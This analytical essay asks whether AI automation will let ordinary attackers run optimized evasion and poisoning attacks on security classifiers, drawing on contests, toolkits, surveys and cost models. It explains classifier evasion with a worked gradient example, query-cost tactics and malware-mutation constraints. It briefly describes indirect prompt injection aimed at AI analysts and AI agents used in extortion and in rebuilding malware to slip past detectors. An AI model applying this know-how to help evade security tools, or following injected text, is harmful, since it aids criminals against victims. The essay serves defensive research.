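# Whether AI automation will bring sophisticated adversarial machine-learning attacks within ordinary attackers' reach

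## Research attacks on security classifiers and what real attackers did instead

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on software that learns from data, and of ways to defend it. Some of the earliest work was on security software. A taxonomy of the field by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists a 2004 demonstration against spam filters and a 2006 attack on programs that generated signatures for computer worms. The field grew quickly after 2013, when two research groups independently worked out how to use a model's internals to calculate inputs that it would get wrong. NIST counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024.

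Companies use machine learning to catch malware, phishing pages and fraud, so criminals have a motive to make it fail. Yet when researchers looked in 2022 for criminals using the kind of calculated attacks developed in research, they found almost none. Phishers were instead blurring logos and misspelling "password". The research attacks took expertise, time and access, and ordinary attackers (criminals or other intruders without machine-learning expertise or a research budget) either lacked these or didn't need them. Free attack toolkits, coding assistants and AI agents, which are language models that run code and tools in a loop, could supply some of what was missing. How much difference that makes depends on what the attackers lacked.

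### How a security classifier reaches a verdict

A security classifier is a machine-learning model that judges whether a file, page, message or account is malicious. Other software usually first converts the input into features, which are numbers that describe it. For a web page, these might include the number of links, the presence of a login form, or measurements taken from a screenshot. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that its outputs match the labels on many examples. The trained model then gives each new page a score, and the system blocks the page if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more malicious pages but also blocks more innocent ones.

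An invented phishing detector with three features is enough to show how an attack works. Let $x_1$ be the share of a page's links that lead to other sites, let $x_2$ be 1 if the page asks for a password and 0 if it doesn't, and let $x_3$ be the amount of ordinary text, in hundreds of words. The score is

$$s = 0.2 + 0.5x_1 + 0.3x_2 - 0.1x_3$$

and the system blocks any page that scores 0.5 or more. A phishing page with $x_1 = 0.8$, $x_2 = 1$ and $x_3 = 1$ scores 0.8, so the system blocks it.

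The gradient of the score lists the rate at which the score changes as each feature changes. Here it equals the weights, (0.5, 0.3, −0.1), and the phisher can use it to see which changes would lower the score. Removing the password form would help, but the phisher needs it to steal passwords. Halving the share of outside links to 0.4 lowers the score by 0.2, and adding two hundred words of text lowers it by another 0.2. The page now scores 0.4 and gets through with its password form still working.

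That is an evasion attack, which changes a malicious input so that a trained classifier passes it as harmless. Formally, the model classifies an input $x$ correctly and $x + \varepsilon$ incorrectly, although both have the same true label. In a neural network the gradient differs from point to point, so the attacker computes it, takes a small step, and computes it again. Altered malware also has to run, a difficulty that the toy example leaves out. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a case study on Windows malware, points out that a change to the features is useful only if somebody can make a real file that has those features.

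An attacker with white-box access knows the model's internals, while one with black-box access sees only its outputs but can still learn a lot about the model from them. If lowering $x_1$ by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.05, the attacker can infer that the weight is 0.5. Real models have far more features, so this takes many queries, though NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000. If the system returns only a verdict, most small changes have no visible effect and the search gets harder. An attacker who can't query the target at all can attack a substitute model and hope that the same attack works on the target.

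A poisoning attack comes earlier, during training. The attacker tampers with the training data so that the model makes the mistakes the attacker wants. In the toy detector, adding wordy phishing pages labeled "harmless" to the training data would make the model even more likely to classify long pages as harmless.

An optimized attack is an evasion or poisoning attack found by systematic search using a model's gradients, scores or verdicts. A lucky guess that fools the same model doesn't count as an optimized attack. Most of the research literature concerns optimized attacks.

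### What attackers were doing in 2022

At a research seminar in Dagstuhl, Germany, in July 2022, people from industry repeatedly said that "real attackers guess." Several attendees, from universities and from companies including Meta and Norton, decided to check. The resulting paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), is the best-known statement of the gap between research and practice. They presented it at a conference in February 2023.

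In 2020, the market-research firm Gartner predicted that 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples by 2022. The AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

An incident database contains only what someone noticed and reported, so the researchers also asked a security company for logs from its commercial phishing detector, a group of image classifiers that check screenshots for logos, login forms and resemblance to known sites. In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages imitating the 40 most targeted domains. It could not confidently classify 9,174 of them, which went to human analysts. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these until they had found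 100 that looked like deliberate attempts to confuse the detector.

The phishers used crude tricks, such as altering the lettering in the company's name (25 times), using a blurry logo (23) and cropping (20). Some just left out the company name (16) or the logo (13). Several of these methods are decades old and were first meant to stop software from reading text in images, but they still made a modern detector's results uncertain.

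Apruzzese and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out gradient methods with certainty, because an image that somebody optimized and an image that somebody blurred on a hunch can look much alike. Their paper ends, "perhaps real attackers do compute gradients—but we cannot prove it yet". NIST describes the case more firmly, as having revealed that attackers do not use optimization. The sample also contains only pages that the detector could not classify confidently. A highly successful optimized attack would have made the detector classify the page as harmless with high confidence, so the page would never have reached the analysts' queue. The logs are therefore good evidence that simple tricks were common and useful, but much weaker evidence that nobody was using more sophisticated methods.

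Facebook's account of its spam defences, in the same paper, gives a reason why the attackers' choices in the phishing logs made sense. Facebook runs every action through four layers, whereas researchers tend to assume a single model that reads a post and returns a decision to allow or block it. The first layer looks for automation, which stops people who send rapid queries to learn how the system responds. The next two check whether the account is fake or stolen, and whether it behaves like a spammer's, for instance by posting too fast. The content classifier that researchers like to attack is the last layer, and few events reach it. A spammer who fails doesn't learn which layer was responsible, and the same post may get a different response on another day. Since a single spam post earns almost nothing, spammers need to post in volume, which the early layers detect.

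This is the company's own description, and it gives no failure rates for any layer. It does show that an easy way to fool the content model would leave most of the spammer's problem unsolved.

### Where the cost of an attack lies

Researchers usually measure the effort a black-box attack takes by counting queries. Data from a 2021 contest suggest this can be badly misleading. According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track*, the organiser's account, contestants received ten phishing pages and had to alter the code, without changing how the pages looked, until seven detectors each scored them below 0.1. Contestants could see the scores, and ties went to whoever had used fewer queries. The organisers had tested the task themselves and found that a perfect result took a few days of intense effort.

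Four teams managed it over the 42 days of the contest, as Apruzzese and colleagues report:

| Final place | Queries | How the team got there |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two people with deep knowledge of web pages; finished on day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | First submission on day 31, last on day 41 |
| 3rd | 608 | One person; finished on day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human effort |

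The winners used the fewest queries and the fourth team by far the most. The fourth team may well have done the least work and the winners the most, though nobody recorded the hours and calendar days are a poor measure of work. The fourth team used many queries in place of the expertise the others relied on. That approach would suit an attacker with no expertise, provided that the target tolerates ten thousand queries, which Facebook's first layer is designed to prevent.

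In a 2020 malware contest described in the paper's appendix, however, the winning attackers used a simple and already familiar technique that needed no gradients. Entrants first submitted detectors, which had to catch at least 90% of malware with no more than 1% false alarms. Others then tried to get 50 malicious programs past them. The best detector had a special defence against people probing it with queries, and it stopped 77% of what the attackers sent, but the winners still got all 50 programs past every detector.

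In July 2022 Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued on Twitter that most of the effort in an attack goes into engineering a tool that can produce many different attacks without leaving a recognisable mark on all of them, rather than into optimization. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if somebody used them at scale. Battista Biggio, one of the researchers behind the 2013 work, replied that he and his colleagues had never meant to defeat a complete antivirus product, only to show that some designs were much less secure than others. The two positions are compatible, but if Berlin is right about the engineering, a toolkit that automates only the optimization leaves attackers with most of the work.

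The research of the time did little to settle this. Apruzzese and colleagues read all 88 papers on attacks on machine learning, or defences against them, that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% used images as test data, and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. One in five experimented on a real deployed system, and 89% considered only neural networks, although many companies use simpler models. More than a quarter did not mention economics. Apruzzese and colleagues added in the slides for their 2023 talk that three papers had given a cost in dollars and none had counted human effort.

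Their main recommendation is therefore that a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do, should cover the whole system and include the costs to both attacker and defender. A rational attacker weighs the benefit of an attack against its cost, including human labour, and a defender should spend money on a countermeasure only if the attack is likely and damaging enough to justify it. After leading simulated attacks on Microsoft's own systems, Anderson (2021) had similarly concluded in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* that ordinary measures such as access control still did the most to protect machine learning.

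### What organisations let outsiders reach

Attackers need access as well as skill, and until 2023 nobody had measured access across many organisations. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey, conducted between April and July 2023, of 271 people who work with AI in industry. It compares what they said an outsider could see or change with what six kinds of attack require. The six are poisoning and backdoors (hidden triggers), which both tamper with training; evasion; and three attacks that copy a model or extract facts about its training data.

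Each of the six attacks was possible against some respondents' systems. White-box evasion was possible against the systems of only 4.1% of respondents, and black-box evasion against those of 34.6%. Outsiders could reach the training data in 6.6% of cases, and 13 of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier survey had assumed an attacker who could alter between 10% and 30% of it. But the figure for direct access greatly understates the exposure, because an attacker could also tamper with data at a public source before an organisation collects it. Of the 71.6% of respondents who kept outsiders away from their training data, about one in six took at least half of it from public sources. That group is about 12% of all respondents, nearly twice the 6.6% whose data outsiders could reach directly. Grosse and colleagues estimated that an attack that needs to alter 5% of the data would be possible in 40.6%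 of cases, though they did not know what quality checks organisations run on public data.

The answers on query limits were the most surprising:

| Queries an outsider may make | Share of respondents | Published black-box evasion attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | – |
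| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Grosse and colleagues read this as a mismatch, because hardly any organisation sets its limit at the number of queries most attacks need. The mismatch is smaller than it looks, since an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works against a system that allows a million. The last three groups that answered add up to about 24% of respondents. Attackers already had enough access to those organisations' systems in 2023 and lacked only the skill or the interest.

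These are averages over every use of AI, from healthcare to cars. About one respondent in seven worked for a cybersecurity company, and three quarters of the companies had their headquarters in Europe or North America. Security products can be much more exposed than the averages suggest, because attackers can buy them. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, mostly argue that companies worry too much about these attacks, and rate white-box evasion as impractical in general. But they make an exception for software that a determined attacker can get a copy of and take apart. Their example is the antivirus product Cylance, whose detector outsiders reverse-engineered and then fooled.

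### Worst cases, and the age of the evidence

Researchers have good reason to assume that attackers have full knowledge of a system, even though critics call such attackers unrealistic. NIST explains that the assumption lets researchers test a system against the worst case, and the field has a long history of defences that survived weak attacks and then fell to stronger ones. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this as a research method and object only to using the worst case to decide what companies should spend money on first.

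The title "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" also makes the question sound narrower than it is, because an attacker can search systematically without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to the objection that real attackers don't compute gradients by modelling one who tries random changes and keeps whichever works best. This is still an optimized attack but requires less mathematics, so evidence that criminals don't compute gradients would not show that they don't search systematically.

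These observations predate capable coding assistants and agents, so they show where attackers started but can't settle what attackers do in 2026. The contests date from 2020 and 2021 and the phishing logs from July 2022, all before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The survey of organisations closed in July 2023. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, still repeated the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade detection, and cited Apruzzese and colleagues as the source.

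## What "within reach" means and the argument that automation will bring it about

The phrase "AI attack" covers several activities, and a rise in one is weak evidence of a rise in the others. "Within reach" is nearly as vague, because a beginner might manage an attack once, at great expense, and still have no reason to repeat it.

### Four kinds of AI attack

The most familiar kind of AI-assisted attack is malware written with AI. Between February 2025 and February 2026, the security company Arctic Wolf found more than 22,000 distinct files that set off its rules for spotting traces of AI, and it concluded that AI had lowered the barrier to making working malware. But malware from a language model may be as easy to detect as any other, and whoever made it may never have thought about the classifier meant to catch it. Anthropic (2025) described a criminal who used its coding agent, Claude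 Code, inside victims' networks in a data-extortion operation, but breaking into a network isn't in itself an attack on a machine-learning model either.

AI can also speed up trial and error. CyberScoop reported on an intruder whose AI agents watched for security products flagging its malware, then modified and rebuilt the malware to get past them. (The targets included military intelligence bodies in Ukrainian and European governments, so this was hardly an ordinary attacker.)

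A third possibility is that AI runs an optimized attack. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) gives a definition that covers both evasion and poisoning:

$$x^\star \in \arg\max_{x' \in \Phi(x)} A(x', y, \kappa)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the set of changed versions of the input $x$ that the attacker can use, $y$ is the input's label and $\kappa$ is what the attacker knows. The objective function $A$ measures how well an attack works, for example by the target model's error, and the attacker looks for the version that makes it largest. In practice, attackers usually stop at a version that works well enough.

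Finally, an attacker can plant text to mislead an AI analyst, a language model that a company uses to examine suspicious files or alerts. This is a form of indirect prompt injection, which *SkillShield* (2026) defines as hostile instructions in outside data that an AI agent processes. A person can write such text by hand, without any search.

In a hypothetical case, a criminal asks a coding assistant to keep rewriting a script until a scanner passes it. If the scanner only looks for known patterns of code, there is no machine-learning model to attack. If the scanner is a classifier, whether this counts as an optimized attack depends on how the assistant uses the results. The assistant is just guessing quickly if it produces a fresh version each time and stops when one passes, but it is carrying out an optimized attack if it keeps the changes that lowered the scanner's score and builds on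 them, like the gradient-free attacker in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*.

The distinction is harder to draw when the scanner returns only "pass" or "block", because repeated blocks give the assistant little information about how to improve its next attempt. Research attacks on image classifiers get around this by starting with an image that already passes and gradually changing it towards the one the attacker wants. It is much less clear what a script halfway between a harmless one and a malicious one would look like, or whether it would run.

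In the other case, a user with no training clicks a button, and a program runs an optimization in the background. This is an optimized attack because the definition concerns the method, not the user's understanding. Artists already do something similar with Nightshade, a free program that alters pictures to corrupt image generators trained on them. The user doesn't need a language model, but somebody must have already built a program for the right kind of target.

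### Possible, affordable or preferred

*AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks*, in Communications of the ACM, describes some attacks as coming "within reach" of criminals with little more than basic computing knowledge. The phrase most naturally means that the attacks are technically possible for these criminals, that is, they could make one work at least once. An attack is affordable if its expected earnings over a whole campaign exceed its cost, and preferred if it earns more than the attacker's other options.

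An attack can be possible but far from affordable. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of bank customers who use their dog's name as a password. Anyone who learns the name of one customer's dog may get into that account, but finding out the names of a million customers' dogs costs far more than the information is worth, so an attacker who considers only the successes will lose money.

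Attackers who can afford a sophisticated attack may still prefer a cheaper one. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of finding passwords in half a million emails from the energy company Enron. A conventional scanning tool cost about $1.50 and found slightly more than 300. Language models cost $60 to $100 and found over 600, with fewer false alarms. Any criminal gang could afford $100, but if checking the false alarms costs nothing, the language model is more profitable only when a password is worth more than about 40 cents.

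Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, criticise evaluators for testing what AI models can do and treating the result as a measure of risk. Whether criminals adopt a technique also depends on whether it saves them money, lets them attack more victims at once, is easy to use, and gets past defences at least as well as their current methods. Language models seemed to meet all these conditions for phishing emails, yet the FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Another count of phishing attacks fell suddenly when a service giving away free web domains shut down. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that the difficulty of writing emails had probably not been limiting phishing, though they acknowledge that adoption may have been slow.

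### What an attack returns

Carlini and colleagues use a toy model in which an attack's value is the profit per victim, times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing the attack. Splitting out the number of attempts and what each one costs gives a slightly fuller version:

$$\text{return} = N \cdot p \cdot v - F - N \cdot c$$

The attacker makes $N$ attempts, each of which costs $c$ and has probability $p$ of succeeding and bringing in $v$. $F$ is the fixed cost of skill and set-up.

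The return is positive only if $pv$ is greater than $c$ and $N$ is greater than $F/(pv-c)$. Suppose that a success brings in $200, one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and an attempt costs $1. Each attempt then earns $1 on average. With a fixed cost of $10,000, the attacker needs 10,000 attempts to break even. If AI cuts the fixed cost to $100, the attacker needs only 100. But if an attempt costs $3, each one loses $1 on average, and the attacker loses money even if acquiring the skill costs nothing.

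The success rate $p$ covers every step from launching the attack to getting paid, so it differs from the success rate a research paper reports against one model. If an attack must beat a classifier, pass a check on the sender's account and then fool a person, doubling its success rate against the classifier can at most double $p$.

The success rate also tends to fall as the attack spreads. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) represents this for software vulnerabilities with a factor $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the rate at which the owners of vulnerable machines patch them. A vendor that updates its classifier has a similar effect. If the success rate halves every day, the attack's total earnings will never exceed about a day and a half of earnings at the original rate, however long the attacker continues.

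Carlini and colleagues argue that unreliable AI is not much of an obstacle to criminals, because if 10% of attempts fail, the value drops by only 10%. That is right about revenue, but profit can drop by much more. For example, a campaign that takes in $1,000 and costs $800 loses half its profit when revenue falls by 10%.

To find out whether an attacker would prefer an optimized attack, we need to compare two returns. Let the subscript 1 stand for the optimized attack and 0 for a simple one, with the same number of attempts and the same value per success. The optimized attack is the better choice if

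$$N\left[(p_1-p_0)v-(c_1-c_0)\right] > F_1-F_0$$

The optimized method is worth using only if its extra successes are worth more than its extra running and set-up costs. If the simple method works nine times in ten, the optimized one can raise the success rate by at most 10 percentage points.

### The argument and where it could fail

SC Media's *Cheap AI has changed the economics of hacking*, an opinion piece, says that expertise used to act as a "natural rate limiter" on attacks and that AI has removed it. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, make a more careful version of this case, which they call the cost collapse argument. They think the main danger of advanced AI in this area is that it could drastically cut the cost of the stages of an attack that used to need time and sophistication. Both are about cyberattacks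 in general. Applied to optimized attacks on security classifiers, the argument needs four premises:

1. Skill is the main thing that keeps ordinary attackers from using optimized attacks.
2. AI removes the need for that skill.
3. The costs that remain are small.
4. Attackers will prefer the result to simpler methods.

The first three, if true, make optimized attacks affordable. Without the fourth, ordinary attackers could afford them and still not use them.

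The main obstacle for ordinary attackers may be lack of access to the target rather than lack of skill. In *Adversarial attacks that matter*, a talk urging researchers to attack real systems, Carlini said that someone attacking a malware detector can barely query it and doesn't know its model or features. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* makes a similar point about network intrusion detectors, which aren't designed for outsiders to query.

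*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines an example from a 2023 paper in which a nurse or doctor attacks a model that flags hospital staff who look at patient records without good reason. The attacker knows the model's internals and at least part of the log of who opened which record. Eykholt and colleagues ask how a nurse would get hold of a model that the IT department runs. They also calculate that 30% of an average week's log is about 24,700 requests, whereas a doctor who works every day and sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140. The doctor would see some of colleagues' requests too, but the gap is more than a hundredfold. Coding help would not supply the missing requests. Somebody in the IT department might have them, but could probably bypass the detector anyway.

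This objection is strong where access is restricted, and much weaker for products that anyone can buy. The clearest test would give experts and beginners the same access to the same deployed system. If only the experts succeeded, the obstacle would be skill, whereas if both groups failed, it would be access. Researchers can't distinguish the two by successfully attacking a model in their own laboratory, because they have given themselves access to it.

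**Does AI remove the need for skill?** Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which makes attacks faster and more numerous. The second premise requires capability uplift. In early 2025, they judged that AI was mostly providing throughput uplift. However, the model they tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved only 11 of their 50 security challenges and is now long out of date.

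A more durable objection is that a beginner doesn't know what to ask for or when the answer is wrong. Drawing on conversations with two researchers at the security company Expel, Scholes (2026) reports in *AI malware* that making AI-written malware effective still takes expertise and that low-skill attackers get low-quality results. A beginner may also need to turn one successful evasion into a tool that keeps working, and Berlin of Sophos considered that engineering the expensive part.

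Evidence from general hacking points the other way. According to Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put the cost of a full AI attempt at attacking a practice network at about £65. More computing time reliably improved the results without requiring more skill from the attacker, so the limit was increasingly money. If the same holds for security classifiers, which differ from practice networks, the objection is much weaker.

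Comparing similar people with and without AI, working against a real product, would settle the matter. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) calls the boost that AI gives an attacker "uplift" and attempts to measure it in cases of actual misuse. These cases involve real criminals but have no control group, since nobody sees what the same criminals would have managed without AI. An experiment in which machine-learning researchers direct an agent shows that the agent can save experts work. It would support the premise only if a beginner could have given the same directions.

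**Are the remaining costs small?** The price of running a language model is easy to look up, and is probably the wrong number to look at. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that a query costs an attacker far more if the system flags it as malicious, because the system may then slow down or ban the account. They write the cost of a search as

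$$Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where $c_0$ is the small cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the additional cost of being caught. They ran five published attacks that use only a model's verdicts against an image classifier, treating the label to be evaded as the flagged one, and in every case at least half the queries were flagged. One attack took 1,752 queries, of which 953 were flagged. If being caught costs a thousand times as much as an ordinary query, those 953 account for more than 99% of the bill.

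Attackers can avoid some flagged queries by sending more unflagged ones. Debenedetti and colleagues reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but one of their stealthiest methods needed at least 350 times as many unflagged queries to eliminate fewer than half of the flagged ones. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) argues that even unflagged queries add up when an attack sends millions of them, and looks for methods that account for both kinds.

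In the formula for an attack's return, the cost of this search belongs to $F$ if the attacker can find one evasion and reuse it, and to $c$ if every malicious file needs its own search. Reuse is far cheaper, but it leaves the defender with only one evasion to learn to recognise. An attacker with a private copy of the target may avoid almost all of the cost of being caught, so the third premise could hold for one product but not another. Useful evidence would be the full cost of each success against a live system, including lost accounts, failed attempts and hours of human work. A low computing bill for attacking a model that answers every query would be weak evidence.

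Allodi and colleagues argue that criminals who attack at scale are "work averse" and won't build a complex new exploit while an old one still brings in enough money. Their model predicts that such attackers will mostly use one vulnerability per version of a program, choose easy ones, and be slow to adopt new ones. Records of two million attack signatures from the security company Symantec supported these predictions. If the same is true of attacks on classifiers, a phisher who can evade detection by blurring a logo has no reason to try a more sophisticated attack.

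However, the prediction assumes that building a new exploit takes much more work than maintaining an old one. If AI makes building easy, the same model predicts that attackers will switch to new exploits sooner. So work aversion is an objection to the fourth premise only if the second or third is in doubt.

The objection that AI also makes the simple methods easier is harder to answer. Rapid7 (2024), a security company, compared making a new variant of existing malware with calculating a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change that fools a model on many different files. It judged the new variant faster and more predictable, partly because a badly placed change can stop the malware from running. An AI assistant can help with either job, so $F_1$ and $F_0$ both fall in the comparison of returns. If AI-written variants also get through more often, $p_0$ rises and the optimized attack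 adds less. The NCSC, the British agency, likewise expects AI to improve existing techniques up to 2027 rather than create new kinds of threat.

The fourth premise would gain support if attackers who could use either simple tricks or optimized attacks chose the optimized ones, especially where defenders had already blocked the simple tricks. It would lose support if attackers who could easily use optimized attacks kept succeeding with simple tricks. A failure to find optimized attacks is weaker evidence against it because, as Apruzzese and colleagues conceded, such attacks can look just like guesswork.

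## Free attack toolkits and what they left the attacker to supply

Long before language models could write useful code, researchers were giving away attack toolkits, which are software libraries that package published attack algorithms for reuse. These toolkits did the mathematics of an optimized attack, so they are an early test of the claim that packaged skill spreads attacks. If ordinary attackers mainly lacked skill, some of them should have used the toolkits, but there is no record of criminals doing so. This may mean that skill was not the main obstacle. But a toolkit supplies only part of the skill that an attack takes, so attackers may still have lacked the rest.

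### Six toolkits

CleverHans was one of the earliest free attack toolkits. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) described it in a technical report, and *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) lists it as a library for measuring how vulnerable a model is to altered inputs. *Foolbox* (2017) introduced a similar package for generating such inputs and comparing how well different models withstand them. IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) added defences. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) lists its intended users as researchers running large experiments and developers building secure applications.

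Two toolkits dealt specifically with malware. The first, gym-malware, was the software behind *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018). It altered Windows programs using reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards. *secml-malware* (Demetrio and Biggio, 2021) presented the second, SecML Malware, a library of white-box and black-box attacks for security testing of Windows malware detectors. It included ways to alter a program that were designed to keep it working. According to *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, a companion program let people without coding skills run the attacks by typing commands.

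Microsoft released Counterfit in May 2021. It began as a collection of scripts for attacking particular models and grew into a tool that automates the use of ART and of a separate toolkit for attacking text models. Microsoft designed it for security professionals and modelled its workflow on programs they already knew, such as Metasploit, a free collection of ready-made attacks on known software flaws. Of 28 organisations Microsoft had surveyed, 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their AI systems. By December 2021 Microsoft was describing Counterfit as "heavily downloaded" by startups, governments and large organisations.

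Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, examined 28 toolkits as they stood in January 2026. Their list includes all of these except gym-malware:

| Toolkit | First paper or release | Attack methods | Stars on GitHub | Any change in the previous 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | 2016 | 18 | 6,402 | No |
| Foolbox | 2017 | 55 | 2,936 | No |
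| ART | 2018 | 74 | 5,784 | Yes |
| SecML Malware | 2021 | 15 | 242 | Yes |
| Counterfit | 2021 | 82 | 904 | No |

A star is a user's bookmark, so it measures interest rather than use. By that measure, the malware toolkit has attracted far less interest than the general ones. Only five of the 28 projects had changed in the previous 180 days, and Owotogbe and colleagues warn that a neglected toolkit may no longer work with current machine-learning software. Such incompatibilities used to be a real nuisance for beginners, but a coding assistant could probably fix many of them now.

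The published accounts of these toolkits mention no criminal who used one. Criminal use would be unlikely to appear in them, because a download leaves no record of its purpose, and a company that catches an altered file can't easily tell which program altered it. As late as October 2025, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, written mostly by Google researchers, said there were "very few cases" of real adversaries using gradient attacks to harm a deployed system.

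### The evasion competitions

The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, held every year from 2019 to 2022, is the closest thing to a public comparison of attacks built by optimization with attacks made by hand. It included the 2020 malware contest and the 2021 phishing contest described earlier. In the malware track, a sandbox (an isolated test machine) checked that each altered program still behaved as it had before.

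About 60 people registered for a 2020 malware-evasion competition, but only five got past even one detector with the malware still working, according to CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes*. The winning pair had an advantage few criminals would have, because they had submitted one of the three detectors themselves and the organisers had given everybody a copy of another.

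Afterwards the organisers ran ten of the programs through VirusTotal, a website that checks files with dozens of antivirus engines. On average 79% of the engines flagged the originals and 62% flagged the winners' versions. An ordinary commercial utility, unrelated to machine learning, brought the figure down to 53%. Ten files are not many, and engines on VirusTotal don't behave exactly like the products people install, but the result is little evidence that sophisticated methods work better.

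Microsoft's *Attack AI systems in machine learning evasion competition* (2021) announced a bonus prize for entries that used Counterfit. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* lists one bonus winner in the malware track, who came neither first nor second, and none in the phishing track. No contestant got all 50 programs past all six malware detectors. The top contestants managed between 25 and 32, and the winners had again submitted a detector of their own.

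Kaspersky, a Russian security company, entered both tracks and published an account of what went wrong. For the malware track, two data scientists and a security expert trained their own detector on a public dataset and used its gradients to decide how to alter the files. The altered files did well against that detector and against others the team had trained on the same data, even those with quite different designs. But five of the six contest detectors still caught them, and the sixth was so poor that almost any change to a file got past it.

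The team then worked out which properties of a file mattered most and changed those directly. This would have been enough for second place if only the detectors' verdicts had counted. But some of the altered programs no longer behaved properly in the sandbox, and Kaspersky finished sixth. Kaspersky concluded in its write-up that simple changes were the winning tactic, despite the many sophisticated academic techniques available.

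Kaspersky's phishing team credited its track win to domain expertise and "pure chance". It had considered training copies of the detectors to attack in private, but collecting the data would have used too many queries. Instead, its members watched the scores and revised their guesses by hand. This loosely resembled what an optimizer does, except that each new idea came from years of looking at real phishing pages.

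The fourth-placed team in that contest did well by sending thousands of queries. But the contestant who sent the most, 110,222, scored 3 points out of 70, according to CUJO AI's full table. Sending many queries evidently doesn't help without a search that works.

In 2022 the organisers dropped the malware track and lifted all limits on queries, and the traffic made their servers unstable. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* notes that the winner of a new face-recognition track had used the most queries, but the phishing winner, Biagio Montaruli, had not. It draws no conclusion from this, but part of the reason may be that small changes to a photograph are much easier to automate than changes to a web page.

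Optimization did much better in Montaruli's later research. *Raze to the Ground* (Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues, 2023) introduced 14 kinds of change that leave a phishing page looking and working as before, and used an algorithm to choose among these and some older ones. With 30 queries, the algorithm completely evaded a set of research detectors. In the earlier study that built those detectors, low-effort changes made without such a search sometimes made a page look *more* malicious. However, the algorithm needs the detector's score, and people first had to study what the detectors measured and invent the changes.

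The contests are a rough guide at best, because contestants chose their own methods, a tie-break based on query count discouraged automated search, and the detectors were unusual. In 2021, the best detectors missed fewer than 0.2% of almost 90,000 malware submissions. But when Kaspersky's team tried harmless programs on the winning detector, it flagged most of them, so no company could have sold it.

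### Keeping the malware working

In the definition of an optimized attack, the attacker searches a set $\Phi(x)$ of usable changed versions of the input $x$. A toolkit supplies the search, but often leaves the attacker to supply the set. For a picture this is easy. The usual choice is

$$\Phi(x) = \{x' : \lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon\}$$

which means every picture that differs from the original by no more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. No comparable formula picks out the altered versions of a program that still run and still do what the criminal wants. Somebody has to know the file format, keep to changes that are safe, and test the results.

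The 2020 contest shows how much this condition matters. During the last five days, a bug made the system accept altered programs even if they crashed. One contestant took the lead in the final hours, and the organisers declared him the winner. He lost first place when they discovered the bug and rechecked the files.

Evasion methods designed to keep malware working sometimes break it. In *Breaking the Black Box*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied two published methods to 48 malicious programs. One broke 4 of them (8%) and the other broke 9 (19%). Attackers can tolerate these failure rates if they can test every file before using it, but testing requires a safe place to run malware and knowledge of what to look for. *Phantomware* (2026), which describes a way of training malware detectors, notes that the number of evasive variants that can be produced depends on the original malware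 as well as the method.

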